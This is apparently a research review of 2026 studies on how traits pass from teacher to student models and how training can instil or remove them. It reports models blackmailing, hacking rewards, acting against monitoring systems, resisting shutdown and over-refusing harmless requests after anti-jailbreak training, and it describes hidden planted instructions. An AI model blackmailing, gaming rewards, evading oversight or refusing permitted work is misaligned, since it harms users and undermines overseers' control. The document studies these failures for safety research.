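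*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) largely attributes the transfer of quirks from teacher to student to subliminal learning. Its evidence includes an experiment in which removing every flagged demonstration of a quirk did not significantly change how often the student later confessed to it. That result alone would fit a persona explanation equally well, since both explanations predict that the trait will survive filtering.

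The results are also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the pretraining-persona explanation. If the model were only learning "I am Gemini" and adopting everything that goes with it, the three traits should rise and fall together, but negative emotion didn't change with the other two.

That leaves mild traces and a persona inferred from the SFT data as the main candidate explanations for date confusion and blackmail. The smooth effect of random mixing slightly supports the persona explanation, but Engels and Nanda don't claim to know which is right. In the toy calculation, the 0.05 points from each unrelated response could represent a faint trace of date confusion or a small clue about what kind of assistant wrote it.

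The blackmail results have a further complication. A model can't blackmail anyone unless it notices that it could, so

blackmail rate = how often it notices × how often it blackmails once it has noticed.

After SFT, Olmo almost never noticed the opportunity for blackmail, so its near-zero score may reflect limited ability. This makes it doubtful that Olmo meets the method's requirement of a second pipeline without the trait. The main comparison is more reliable because it used the pretrained Gemini every time. Gemini trained on Olmo's responses noticed the opportunity slightly less often, but it also had the lowest rate of blackmail among the runs in which it did notice, so missing the opportunity doesn't fully explain its lower score.

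### Tests with open models

Few researchers can retrain Gemini, so Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, repeated parts of the study with models that anyone can download. Conmy had worked on the SFT comparison but did this work as an independent researcher. The experiments used 20,000 prompts from the same source as before. Each teacher and student came from different model families, which mostly rules out subliminal learning.

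For blackmail, the teacher was Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, which blackmails almost every time in the version of the scenario Conmy used. The student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which had already gone through chat training.

| Training given to Nemotron | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| Gemma's responses to all the prompts | 25.8% |
| The same, without the 844 role-play prompts | 26.2% |
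| The same, with Qwen's responses to the 844 role-play prompts | 8.7% |

The central result from Gemini also holds here. Deleting the role-play prompts had no effect on blackmail, but having another model answer them cut it by two thirds. The two-thirds figure pools three training runs, with blackmail rates from 21% to 31%.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even if the data is harmless, as *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* points out, so part of the rise might not come from Gemma's character. That part is probably small, because the run that scored 8.7% still used Gemma's responses for almost 96% of the prompts.

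Not every student model learned to blackmail. After Conmy trained the pretrained Qwen3.5-9B on Gemma's responses, it blackmailed in at most 1% of runs. A much smaller Llama model mostly failed to follow the scenario, and in one version it wrote up to 80 emails in other characters' names. As with Olmo, a low score from a weak model doesn't show that its training data is safe.

Conmy's results for negative emotion are harder to reconcile with Gemini's. The pretrained Qwen became more distressed after training on responses from Gemma 3 27B than on those from a Llama model, so the teacher did matter. The effect was mild, with many scores of 1 or 2 out of 10, but it persisted after filtering. Conmy first removed 1,011 responses that an autorater had scored at 1 or above, which left an average score of 0.68. Conmy then ran the autorater several times and removed any response flagged in at least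 one pass. This removed 1,988 responses, and the average was still 0.63. Nearly all of the extra deletions were borderline cases.

Conmy also tested one of the persona explanations directly. Qwen might have learned from Gemma's responses to identify itself as Gemma, then behaved as it predicted Gemma would. Removing every response that mentioned Gemma, Google or a few related names stopped Qwen from identifying itself as Gemma, but its responses showed just as much distress as before.

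The most striking example involved Chinese state censorship. Qwen3.5-9B denied about 44% of documented facts on subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs, while the pretrained Llama 3.2 3B denied about 1%. After training on Qwen's responses, Llama denied about 35%, even though Conmy had removed the responses a classifier flagged as sensitive in China, which were only 4 in 20,000. Early follow-up work by two other researchers suggests that some of the effect may come from more general political content.

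Adding good answers also worked here, after deletion had failed. Conmy wrote 660 new prompts about China and added them to the training data. The student's rate of denial rose to 48% with Qwen's answers and fell to about 5% with answers from the more honest Gemma 3.

Date confusion is the one trait Conmy couldn't study. Eleven Gemma and Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Flash, each summarised 64 documents from 2026, and the autorater found no doubt about the date in any response. Conmy couldn't tell whether the trait was absent or the test was too weak to reveal it. A reader of Google DeepMind's post ran a quick test and found date disbelief in two Gemma models, though not much more than in a Qwen model. The trait may be less specific to Google's models than the original study suggests, and how often it appears probably depends a lot on the prompts.

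### When filtering does work

Filtering sometimes works. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee, supervised by Engels and Nanda, tested it on a wider range of behaviours in Olmo 3 7B. They began with a simple case with a known cause. They trained the model on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations, after which it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. A language model then scored each example for its likely influence, and the researchers removed the worst 6,000. This removed 97% of the bad advice and reduced misalignment to zero, whereas removing 6,000 examples at random only reduced it to 13.9%.

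They then applied the same methods to seven behaviours that Olmo shows after ordinary SFT, such as presenting both sides of an argument, leaning liberal and telling users that their feelings are valid. They trained on about 25,000 examples, ranked them by their apparent influence on each behaviour, removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing the same number at random. Removing the top 10% didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less, even though only about 0.2% of the examples contained anything like it.

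Refusal of harmful requests was the exception. Training only on coding problems made the model lean liberal and present both sides, but it did not increase refusals. Removing the highest-ranked examples reduced refusals, and adding such examples to a model trained only on coding problems brought them back.

Rosser and Lee think the difference lies in what the model knew before SFT. SFT had to teach Olmo refusal, but Olmo may already have learned an assistant character, with traits such as balance and mild liberalism, during midtraining. This is a further stage of text prediction on chosen documents, including many examples of an assistant answering questions. Almost any SFT data can then bring that character out, much as fine-tuning on bad medical advice probably just strengthened a concept of harmfulness that the model already had.

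They checked this by starting from a version of Olmo that had not gone through midtraining. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially for "your feelings are valid", but still less well than they expected, so midtraining can't be the whole explanation.

Their experiment was also much smaller in scale than real SFT. It used about 1% of Olmo's data and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. The resulting model gave usable assistant-like answers 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the released one, so their results may partly reflect how well the model had learned to act as a chatbot at all. One of their more surprising findings, that removing bold type from training documents didn't make the model use it less, is also in doubt. A reader's quick replication suggested that the model does use less bold if one edits the right documents.

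### Finding the responses to replace

These experiments suggest that developers should replace responses that teach a bad trait instead of just deleting them. But a replacement teacher can pass on other traits of its own. The Qwen model that made Nemotron less likely to blackmail also taught Llama to deny what happened at Tiananmen. Dependence on the teacher can also be useful, since Engels and Nanda expect a good trait to be easier to pass to later models once one teacher has it.

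Developers also need to know which responses to replace. The relevant prompts were easy to guess for date confusion, but role-play was a much less obvious cause of blackmail. Engels noticed it only after testing separate parts of Olmo's SFT data and finding that one with a lot of role-play had a large effect. Conmy isn't sure whether AI systems could automate this kind of search or whether a person needs to judge which related traits to try.

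People are not very good at spotting such causes by reading the data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in unrelated situations. They found 6,575, covering eight behaviours including resisting shutdown and recommending self-harm. When they showed 64 datasets to machine learning researchers and asked which behaviour each would cause, the researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

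The search selected datasets whose effects were hard to predict, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training data has such effects. They do occur in commercial training, though. Ye and colleagues cite a business-skills dataset that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7, which turned out to make the model more dishonest. A leading language model predicted the effects of the 64 datasets with 86% accuracy, so an automated check of training data could catch problems that human reviewers miss. But larger models weren't reliably better at this, so developers can't assume that the next generation will catch what current models miss.

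## Training Gemini to keep desired traits in new situations

To remove a trait from Gemini, developers first have to find the training responses that teach it. To add one, they can write the responses themselves, but making the trait carry over to situations those responses don't cover is harder.

In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, Google DeepMind's interpretability group tried to teach Gemini 3 Flash principles that would guide it even in situations very unlike its training. The group used midtraining and SFT, which both come before reinforcement learning. This fits Google DeepMind's finding that most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour comes from pretraining and SFT.

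### From a list of traits to training data

The group began with a traits document, a short list of the traits it wanted Gemini to have. For midtraining, it generated Reddit threads, blog posts, emails and research papers from an imaginary world in which Gemini already had these traits. Gemini learned to predict this text as it would any other. For SFT, the group generated chats in which the assistant showed a trait without mentioning it.

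A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the chats in several steps:

1. The group split the traits document into pieces, such as single traits.
2. For each piece, Pro invented a situation in which the trait would matter and turned it into a user's message.
3. A critique step checked that the message was realistic and would really test the trait. It helped to look at how a model answered with no special instructions. If the answer was full of platitudes, the message could be changed to force closer attention to the details.
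4. Pro answered the message with the trait in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.
5. In a separate conversation, Pro revised its answer to fit the trait more closely, but without making a show of it.
6. An autorater threw out unrealistic or poor answers, and a further filter removed prompts that were too similar.

The group deleted the system prompts before training. Suppose Pro's instructions were to be candid about risks, and it warned a user against their plan to remortgage the house. Gemini 3 Flash would train on only the user's message and the candid reply, so it would learn to be candid without being told to.

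Critique and rewriting seemed to matter most. When the budget is limited, the group recommends reserving the best model for this stage, because a model rewriting even a bad draft can produce a better answer than it would on its own first attempt.

### Four tests unlike the training data

The training chats were single exchanges in which a user wanted advice about something difficult. The group chose four tests that each differed from these chats in at least one important way.

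| Test | What happens | Main difference from the training chats |
|---|---|---|
| Delusion validation | Gemini plays a therapist, and another model plays a client who tries to get it to confirm their delusions | A long conversation with growing pressure |
| ODCV | Gemini works as an agent with a strong incentive to break a rule | Tools, and a conflict between ethics and performance |
| Agentic misalignment | Gemini handles a company's email and faces a conflict with its goal or a threat to its autonomy | Tools, several turns and a reason to leak information |
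| Audit agents | Another model spends five turns trying to make Gemini violate a particular trait | An opponent that adapts to Gemini's replies |

Adding the synthetic chats to Gemini's SFT data improved its behaviour on all four tests, with gains ranging from mild to significant. Midtraining helped on most of the tests, often adding to the gains from SFT. Capabilities stayed roughly the same in side-by-side comparisons of chat responses and on SWE-Bench, a test of programming agents.

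The audit is the least independent of these tests, because it looks for violations of the traits that the group trained and the group used its results to improve the method. The group thought tuning against the audit was safer than tuning against the other tests, because the auditor can escalate, back off or change its approach before each message and so is harder to overfit. The audit also reveals failures that a single exchange can't, such as a model abandoning its opinion after a user disagrees with it.

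The other three tests are better evidence that the traits generalised. Learning only to give thoughtful advice would not obviously make an assistant follow rules better while using tools.

The group also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. This ratio can improve even as the preferred response becomes less likely. For example, if both responses start with a probability of 0.1, and the preferred one falls to 0.08 while the rejected one falls to 0.001, the ratio rises from 1 to 80. Something like this happened with ordinary DPO. A bounded version avoided the problem and sometimes did slightly better than SFT, but it was harder to keep stable, and the group didn't think it was worth using.

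### "What is 1+1?"

One of the traits was "appropriate agency". To teach it, the group generated chats in which a user's request was unclear and the assistant asked for clarification. Gemini then started asking for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

Each training example was reasonable by itself. But if every request in the data is unclear, the rules "ask when the request is unclear" and "always ask" fit the data equally well. The group thinks the same thing can happen with any trait. A dataset full of situations that call for a trait can teach the model to show it everywhere.

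Ordinary data helps to rule this out. If 1,000 unclear requests were mixed with 9,000 ordinary ones that the assistant simply answers, a model that always asks for clarification would get 90% of the examples wrong. The group found that mixing its synthetic chats with Gemini's usual SFT data helped a lot. Training on the synthetic chats alone, after the usual SFT, was much more likely to make the model behave strangely.

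Leaving out ordinary data can also make a model look safer than it is. None of the synthetic chats involved tools, and Gemini sometimes became worse at using tools when no ordinary data was mixed in. In ODCV, a model that can no longer use a tool may make up a reason for not using it, which can look like a principled refusal. A safety score from a test like this means little unless the model can still do the task.

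To find repeated patterns before training, the group built a check with three steps:

- *Scan.* A language model reads batches of the data and lists recurring features of structure, style or behaviour.
- *Cluster.* The system merges similar features and keeps only those that appeared in more than one scan.
- *Autorate.* An autorater for each remaining feature counts how often it appears in a larger sample, using both a loose and a strict definition.

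When Gemini was doing worse on the delusion test, the check showed that too many of the training responses opened by validating the user's emotions. The group suspected that this led Gemini to accept the user's delusions as well.

The group tested this by removing the responses with that kind of opening and retraining. In a separate run, it removed responses that began by directly agreeing or disagreeing with the user's premise. Each pattern had appeared in more than 20% of the data.

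| Pattern removed from the training data | How often the model showed it before | How often it showed it after |
|---|---|---|
| Opening with direct agreement or disagreement | 52% | 41% |
| Opening with emotional validation | 26% | 20% |

Neither change affected the delusion scores, so the group's suspicion about emotional validation was probably wrong. All three models trained on synthetic chats did about equally well, and much better than a model trained without them.

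The changes in style were also modest. Removing every response the group had flagged made each habit only about a fifth less common. Some of what remained may be Gemini's normal style, but the result resembles the earlier failures to filter out date confusion and blackmail. The check is good at finding habits that a safety test would miss, but it doesn't show which of them matter.

### Reciting a trait without acting on it

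The group also asked its models questions such as "What are three important values?" An autorater scored each point in the answer from 0 to 2 on how well it matched the traits document. Midtraining raised these scores much more than SFT alone did.

But the first midtrained models that could recall the traits didn't reliably show them in conversation. Using invented documents to teach Gemini what it was supposed to be like was easier than changing how it behaved. A reader of the Google DeepMind post worried about a more extreme version of this problem, in which a model keeps describing itself as nice and aligned while it hacks its monitoring or copies itself to other computers. ODCV and the email test offer some protection against this because they measure what the model does, but they would be less useful against a model that recognised the test.

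Midtraining was also hard to get working. The group spent many weeks of staff time without a positive result, and the training often severely damaged Gemini's capabilities. Starting from a model that had only been pretrained probably helped, because such a model learns its chat skills in SFT, after midtraining. Midtraining a finished chatbot can erase those skills.

The group also improved the documents. It now plans each one around which trait it shows, how Gemini shows that trait and why the action is an example of it. In an invented example, the trait is honesty about uncertainty. Gemini tells an engineer that it can't confirm a load calculation, and the engineer quotes its explanation in an email to a colleague. Chloe Li and colleagues, whose method the group adapted, had found that teaching the reasons for a behaviour can make it generalise better.

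Many early documents had the same plot, in which someone gets angry with Gemini and then realises it was right. The group found the message muddled and banned the plot, along with anything that read like corporate propaganda. The group also had more success with a fuller traits document that explained how to weigh traits against each other and when not to follow one. These are impressions from comparing datasets that worked with ones that didn't, since the group mostly didn't test the changes separately.

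OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) gives more reason for caution about midtraining. Researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, a second copy on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither set. All three then learned to reason through SFT and reinforcement learning, with no safety training.

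On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. In more realistic chats, the copy trained on documents about good AIs and the copy trained on documents about bad AIs behaved about equally well on most tests, and as well as or better than the copy with no extra documents. On agent tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

The two studies don't directly conflict. OpenAI's documents were fictional scenarios about AIs in general, while Google DeepMind's described Gemini. Google DeepMind also followed the documents with chats that showed the behaviour, and didn't report testing the traits after further reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's results for SFT are therefore more convincing than its results for midtraining, but it's unclear how well the effects of either last through later training.

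Reinforcement learning can also teach good traits directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded an OpenAI model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The improvements extended to kinds of tasks not used in training and persisted under adversarial pressure.

### Giving the same answer to a differently worded question

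Synthetic chats are most useful when a model doesn't yet behave as its developers want. Often, though, the model already behaves that way when asked plainly, and fails only because of something irrelevant in the prompt. It might agree with a user's mistaken opinion (*sycophancy*), or answer a dangerous request because the user presented it as fiction (a type of *jailbreak*).

For these cases, Irpan, Turner, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two methods of using the model's good answers to correct its bad ones (*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, 2025).

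The first, Bias-augmented Consistency Training (BCT), came from earlier work by other researchers. Irpan and colleagues illustrate it with the question "What is 2+2?", to which the model answers "4". They then add a misleading hint that a maths expert usually answers 5, and train the model to give its original answer. Suppose the hint lowers the probability of "4" from 0.95 to 0.4. The usual SFT penalty, −ln p, is then 0.92. If training restores the original probability, the penalty falls to 0.05.

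The second method, Activation Consistency Training (ACT), was new. It works on the model's *activations*, the numbers that its layers compute as it reads a prompt. ACT penalises the squared distance between the activations for the prompt with the hint and those for the clean prompt:

loss = average of ‖h(prompt with hint) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²,

where h₀ comes from the model before training. The average covers every layer, but only the words that the two prompts share at the end. Including all the words made training unstable.

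Irpan and colleagues had reason to think this might work. When they copied the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, while it read a misleading prompt, the model avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying them into a single middle layer raised the rate to only 65%.

For sycophancy, the researchers trained on multiple-choice questions in which the user favoured a wrong answer, then tested the models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. For jailbreaks, they used 830 to 1,330 harmful requests that the model refused when asked directly but answered when the requests were disguised. They also tried DPO, and ordinary SFT on answers from older models. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash separately for sycophancy and jailbreaks, with the following results.

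| Training | Avoids sycophancy | Accuracy on plain MMLU | Jailbreaks that succeed (ClearHarm) | Harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 90.3% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 89.2% | 89.1% | 2.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 86.7% | 87.8% | 52.2% | 95.2% |
| DPO | 73.0% | 89.6% | 3.5% | 63.8% |
| Older models' answers | 81.4% | 66.4% | 11.2% | 87.5% |

BCT stopped nearly all the jailbreaks, but Gemini also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. These were written to look harmful, so the rate in ordinary use would be lower. The training data included no harmless requests that the model should answer. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding some would fix the problem, but they didn't test this.

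Gemini had little room to improve on sycophancy, and ACT made almost no difference. The gains were larger in the open Gemma models. In Gemma 3 27B, for example, the rate of avoiding sycophancy rose from 67.8% to 79.5% with BCT and to 80.1% with ACT.

Using the model's own answers has two advantages. Developers don't have to rewrite a separate dataset if they change their minds about how Gemini should refuse, and they avoid teaching it the mistakes of a weaker model. The large drop in MMLU accuracy in the last row came from training on answers by GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model. The evidence for the second advantage is mixed, however, because in the jailbreak experiment, where the older answers came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the resulting model answered more harmless requests than the one trained with BCT.

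BCT and ACT also seem to change a model in different ways. BCT reduced sycophancy in Gemma 3 4B but moved the model's activations further from those for the clean prompt, while ACT barely reduced the penalty that BCT uses. So two models can learn to ignore the same hint through different internal changes, and similar scores on this test don't guarantee that they will respond alike to another kind of pressure.

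Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, developed a newer form of the method.

In their version, the model trains on its own responses instead of copying fixed ones. It answers the prompt with the hint, and a frozen copy of the original model, which sees the prompt without the hint, scores each word. For example, if the model gives the hinted answer a probability of 0.6 and the frozen copy gives it 0.1, training makes that answer less likely. Across three open models, this cut sycophancy from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for BCT, and it damaged other abilities less than BCT did.

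### When the model's own answers are bad

Consistency training relies on the model behaving well when asked plainly. Irpan and colleagues kept only examples where it did, and warned that the method could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute on models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. They trained some of them to be sycophantic using only maths conversations in which the user's answer was correct and the model confirmed it. Many of these models then confirmed wrong answers too. The imagined assistant from the start of the report went wrong in the same way.

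| Bad behaviour | Average change after BCT | Average change after ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

Africa and Mani think that reward hacking is brittle, because it takes many forms and small changes to a prompt can disrupt it, whereas agreeing with the user is a simple behaviour that works almost anywhere. Their models' answers to clean prompts were often already sycophantic, so training on those answers reinforced the sycophancy. The increase in sycophancy after BCT could be chance, since it fell in 7 of the 20 runs, but after ACT it fell in only 2 of 20. Consistency training can therefore spread good behaviour to new prompts, but it can't be relied on to correct a goal the model has already learned wrongly.

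### Implanted beliefs and later training

Developers may also want a trait to survive training that pushes against it. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested whether invented documents could control what a model learns from later reward hacking.

A model that learns to hack its rewards can become misaligned more broadly. One remedy is *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this case. This gives the model less reason to learn that it is badly behaved. But it only works if developers control the training prompts. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether a model could learn the same message before that training.

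They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to expose faults in tests, mixed with an equal number of ordinary documents. The model seemed to accept the idea. It spoke well of reward hacking, applied the idea to related tasks, defended it in debates, and approved of examples of its own hacking.

They then gave the model coding problems with incorrect tests, hints about how to cheat and a reward for passing. They averaged ten measures of misalignment, including whether the model would frame a colleague or use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. Models trained on the documents ended up more misaligned (0.37 to 0.55 in four runs) than ordinary Llama models that had learned to hack (0.25 to 0.36 in five runs). Inoculation prompts kept misalignment close to the level of models that never learned to hack.

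The documents had already made the model much more likely to act against the monitoring system before it learned to hack, which accounts for part of the gap. Without that measure, the averages were:

| Model | Before learning to hack | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Llama trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

In another experiment, invented documents did steer later learning. Jose and Stastny wrote roughly 19,000 documents claiming that AIs which hack rewards tend to judge actions by their consequences. After a Llama model trained on these documents learned to hack rewards, it justified actions by their consequences much more often. Llama without the document training didn't show this change, so the documents had created a new link between reward hacking and this kind of reasoning.

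Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can add a new association more easily than they can override an old one. Pretraining has presumably already linked reward hacking with bad behaviour, and the documents may have strengthened that link by discussing hacking so much. This explanation is plausible but not established. Jose and Stastny used one model and one set of coding problems, and trained only a small set of added parameters. They acknowledge that a larger or better-designed set of documents might work.

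The Gemini group wanted good traits to appear in new situations after training, and it used chats to demonstrate them. Jose and Stastny had a different aim. They used documents alone to change the meaning of a bad behaviour, then rewarded that behaviour. Their result doesn't contradict the finding that SFT improved Gemini on all four tests, and it provides little evidence about consistency training, which they didn't try. But it suggests that a model's statements about its values are weak evidence of what it will learn next. A more direct test for Gemini would be to train it on the synthetic chats, reward it for hacking and then repeat the four tests.

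## From gridworlds to Gemini: test beds and access to production training

Only people inside Google could run that test, because it needs an early version of Gemini and Google's own fine-tuning data. The team has also trained agents in gridworlds, which anyone with a decent computer can do. What the team can learn from an experiment depends a lot on the test bed.

### What each test bed offers

DeepMind published its collection of gridworlds for safety research in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). Each environment is a small board of cells that illustrates one safety problem. These worlds are abstract and not always intuitive, but they keep the learning problem very simple and have few confounding factors. The paper also suggests using them as minimal safety checks, since an algorithm that misbehaves on a tiny board is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated real setting. An algorithm that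 passes these checks may still fail elsewhere.

The table compares gridworlds with the team's other main test beds. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from some point in its training.

| Test bed | What researchers control | What they can see | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworlds (Monster Gridworld, Tree Gridworld, the camera task) | The rules, the reward and every training situation | Every action, and sometimes the best possible strategy | Whether a failure can happen, and which change in training prevents it |
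| 3D agents (the agent that followed a bad guide) | The landscape, the reward and the other characters | Behaviour, but not always what the agent could have done instead | Whether a failure can appear in an agent built for another purpose |
| One-layer transformers (grokking) | All the data, the weight decay and the random seed | Every parameter, and sometimes the exact method the network uses | Why training replaces one solution with another |
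| Open Gemma models (consistency training) | Any further training | Responses and internal activations | How fine-tuning changes a real language model |
| Gemini checkpoints (the 2026 studies) | Which training stages to include, and the fine-tuning data | Responses, alongside those of the released model | Where a released model's behaviour comes from |

The small test beds are best for finding causes. When Shah and colleagues lengthened the training episodes in Monster Gridworld, they knew that nothing else had changed. They could be less sure of the cause of the 3D agent's behavior, because it may not have been able to find the right route without a guide.

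One-layer transformers also take so little compute that Varma and colleagues could train 200 of them to look for semi-grokking, which would be infeasible with Gemini. But a network that adds numbers has no goal that could misgeneralize. By 2024 the team had decided not to invest further in this kind of research because it had mostly not led to better safety methods, though they still hoped others would pursue it.

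Gemma models are a compromise. They are real language models that anyone can download, retrain and look inside. The team has released Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools that break Gemma 3's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. But results from Gemma don't always carry over to Gemini. Activation Consistency Training made Gemma 3 27B much less sycophantic but hardly changed Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was less sycophantic to begin with.

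### Why the team moved towards Gemini

For years the team avoided the safety problems that were current priorities for Gemini. Shah and Farquhar explain that these problems took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for the risks of more advanced AI. The team preferred more conceptual approaches that it thought could scale to superintelligence.

In their July 2026 summary, they describe a change of strategy and a fairly new area of work called Deep Alignment. Its researchers look for projects whose results are likely to generalise to future systems, then work closely with the Gemini teams to get them into the released model. Shah and Farquhar give three reasons for the change:

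- *Similarity.* Current models are probably similar enough to future systems that could greatly speed up AI research. Progress on aligning the current ones therefore has a good chance of transferring.
- *Path dependence.* The way developers build models now may affect the alignment of later ones. Their example is whether a model's written reasoning stays readable.
- *Short timelines.* If a near-future version of Gemini ends up driving AI research, that version needs to be aligned.

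The third reason holds even if nothing transfers to later systems. The team's experiments, in which Gemini 3 Flash picked up traits from responses written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, give some support to the second reason. If developers keep training new models on old models' responses, a trait could persist for several generations.

The first reason is the most doubtful. In a recruitment post from the same month, Farquhar and Shah still expect much of the work on current systems won't generalise to systems that pose significant risks. The two positions are compatible if Deep Alignment can pick out the work that will generalise. But nobody can do that reliably yet, and the dangerous systems needed to test it don't exist.

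The change was already under way when Wiblin interviewed Shah on December 4, 2025. Shah said the team had plenty of ideas, but implementing them was harder. Over the previous year or two, the team had needed more people who would do the obvious thing and get it into the product, rather than find the ideal method and write a paper about it. Software engineering had become more important relative to machine learning research.

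Farquhar and Shah expect implementation to take up a growing share of the team's effort, mainly through Deep Alignment and through monitoring and restricting AI agents. They warn applicants that the exact work in Deep Alignment will probably keep changing. The team also plans to keep researching how to align very powerful systems, because it knows of no other approach that might still work as AI becomes much more capable.

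### What the Gemini studies used

The 2026 studies relied on four things that outsiders either can't get or can't combine in the same way:

- *Pretrained checkpoints.* With these, Google DeepMind could train the same starting model in several ways and compare the results.
- *The SFT mixture.* This is Google's own collection of prompts and example responses for Gemini.
- *Production models.* Outsiders can query the released versions, but can't compare them with versions that stopped at an earlier stage.
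- *User logs.* The prompts from AI Studio reflect what people really ask, which a designed test may not.

### One model, about a hundred requirements

The team's access doesn't give it control over what Google releases, and Shah told 80,000 Hours that its role is advisory. If he thinks something is wrong, he tells his manager, Anca Dragan, who now co-leads Gemini's post-training (the training that follows pretraining). If she agrees, she can pass on a recommendation not to launch the model. But Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule the team.

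Shah doesn't think the team needs a veto, because he doesn't see the team as an adversary of the company. He says the bigger obstacle is that Google has to produce a single set of parameters for Gemini that meets perhaps 100 requirements, such as following instructions, behaving safely, responding quickly and speaking many languages. The requirements interact, so a training change that improves safety can make the model worse at something apparently unrelated.

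Even small risks add up across so many requirements. If a change has an independent 1% chance of breaking each of 100 requirements, the chance that it breaks none is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so nearly two changes in three would break at least one. In the team's own experiments, synthetic chats about good character sometimes made Gemini worse at using tools, and training against jailbreaks made it refuse more harmless requests.

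Shah therefore thinks outsiders should treat an AI company as apathetic about safety, even though he believes Google does care. The company can make only a few safety changes at a time, and anyone who wants one should explain exactly what to do and why it won't hurt anything else.

Google can react to some problems more quickly by adjusting filters outside the model, which it can target at particular prompts. A filter might stop a dangerous answer from reaching a user, but it can't change the model's goal.

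Shah considers datasets, metrics, evaluations and monitors fairly easy to adopt. He would find a new dataset compelling if it improved a metric he cared about without worsening three others it might plausibly have affected. He is less keen on methods that delay each response, or that require several teams to coordinate because they involve both a model's internal workings and the software around it.

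By this standard, the finding that SFT produces much of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour is convenient, because a change to SFT can be as simple as a new dataset. MONA would be harder to adopt because developers would have to change how reinforcement learning assigns credit and collect much more feedback on individual steps. Shah guessed that this feedback might improve current models' abilities, since it would show which steps were good, not only whether the final result was. But he said this was speculation that the MONA experiments hadn't tested.

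### Agents that compare two models

To look for side effects that nobody had thought to test for, Google DeepMind's interpretability group built *model-diffing agents*, which question two models and report how their behaviour differs. The name comes from programming, where a "diff" lists the changes between two versions of a file.

Each agent is a language model with instructions and a tool for sending messages to both models. It works as follows:

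1. It starts from one of 50 seed prompts, such as a request for a haiku or a question about removing a wine stain, then writes prompts of its own.
2. It can request up to five parallel responses from each model. It sees the responses but not the models' reasoning.
3. If it notices a possible difference, it tries other prompts, including some that might disprove its idea.
4. Within 10 turns, it reports a difference and when that difference occurs, or reports that it found none.

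The instructions tell the agent to assume at first that the models are identical, because chance differences are common. Suppose two identical models each use a bulleted list in half of their answers. If the agent compares five answers from each, it will see lists in all five from one model and none from the other once in 512 comparisons, on average. But an agent that checks 100 independent features like this has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one such split. If the pattern also holds on new prompts, it is much less likely to be a coincidence.

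The group ran the agent 50 times on pairs of Gemini models, which produced nearly 50 findings, then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to pick the three most interesting for each pair. They included:

- When Gemini 2.5 Pro refused to help with weapons or violence, it often added details of suicide helplines. Gemini 3 Pro gave them only if the user mentioned self-harm.
- Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite refused unsafe requests with a stock phrase. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sometimes complied, but when it refused it explained why and suggested safer alternatives.
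- Gemini 3 Flash could write text of an exact length, which Gemini 2.5 Flash often couldn't. But when asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, it always chose a male hero and often called him Elias Thorne.

The researchers confirmed these differences in spot checks. A standard safety test would probably have caught the unsafe answers, but few people would write a test for Elias Thorne.

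The group also tested the agent on differences it had planted by giving one copy of a model a hidden instruction that applied only under some condition. For example, one model was told to reply in French when the prompt had fewer than 30 words. The agent often identified both the instruction and the condition. In the French example, it reported that the model switched to French for prompts shorter than about 175 characters. When the two models were identical, it rarely reported a difference.

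The agent was much better at finding what had changed than at finding the conditions under which the change appeared. One of the hidden instructions applied only to prompts with spelling errors, and none of the seed prompts had any. In one example from that test, the agent missed the planted change and instead reported a difference in how the models answered "Are you Gemini?" The researchers caution that the pattern might be due to their choice of behaviours and conditions. But the weakness is worrying for anyone looking for goal misgeneralization, where the bad behaviour may appear only in situations that neither the designers nor the agent think to try.

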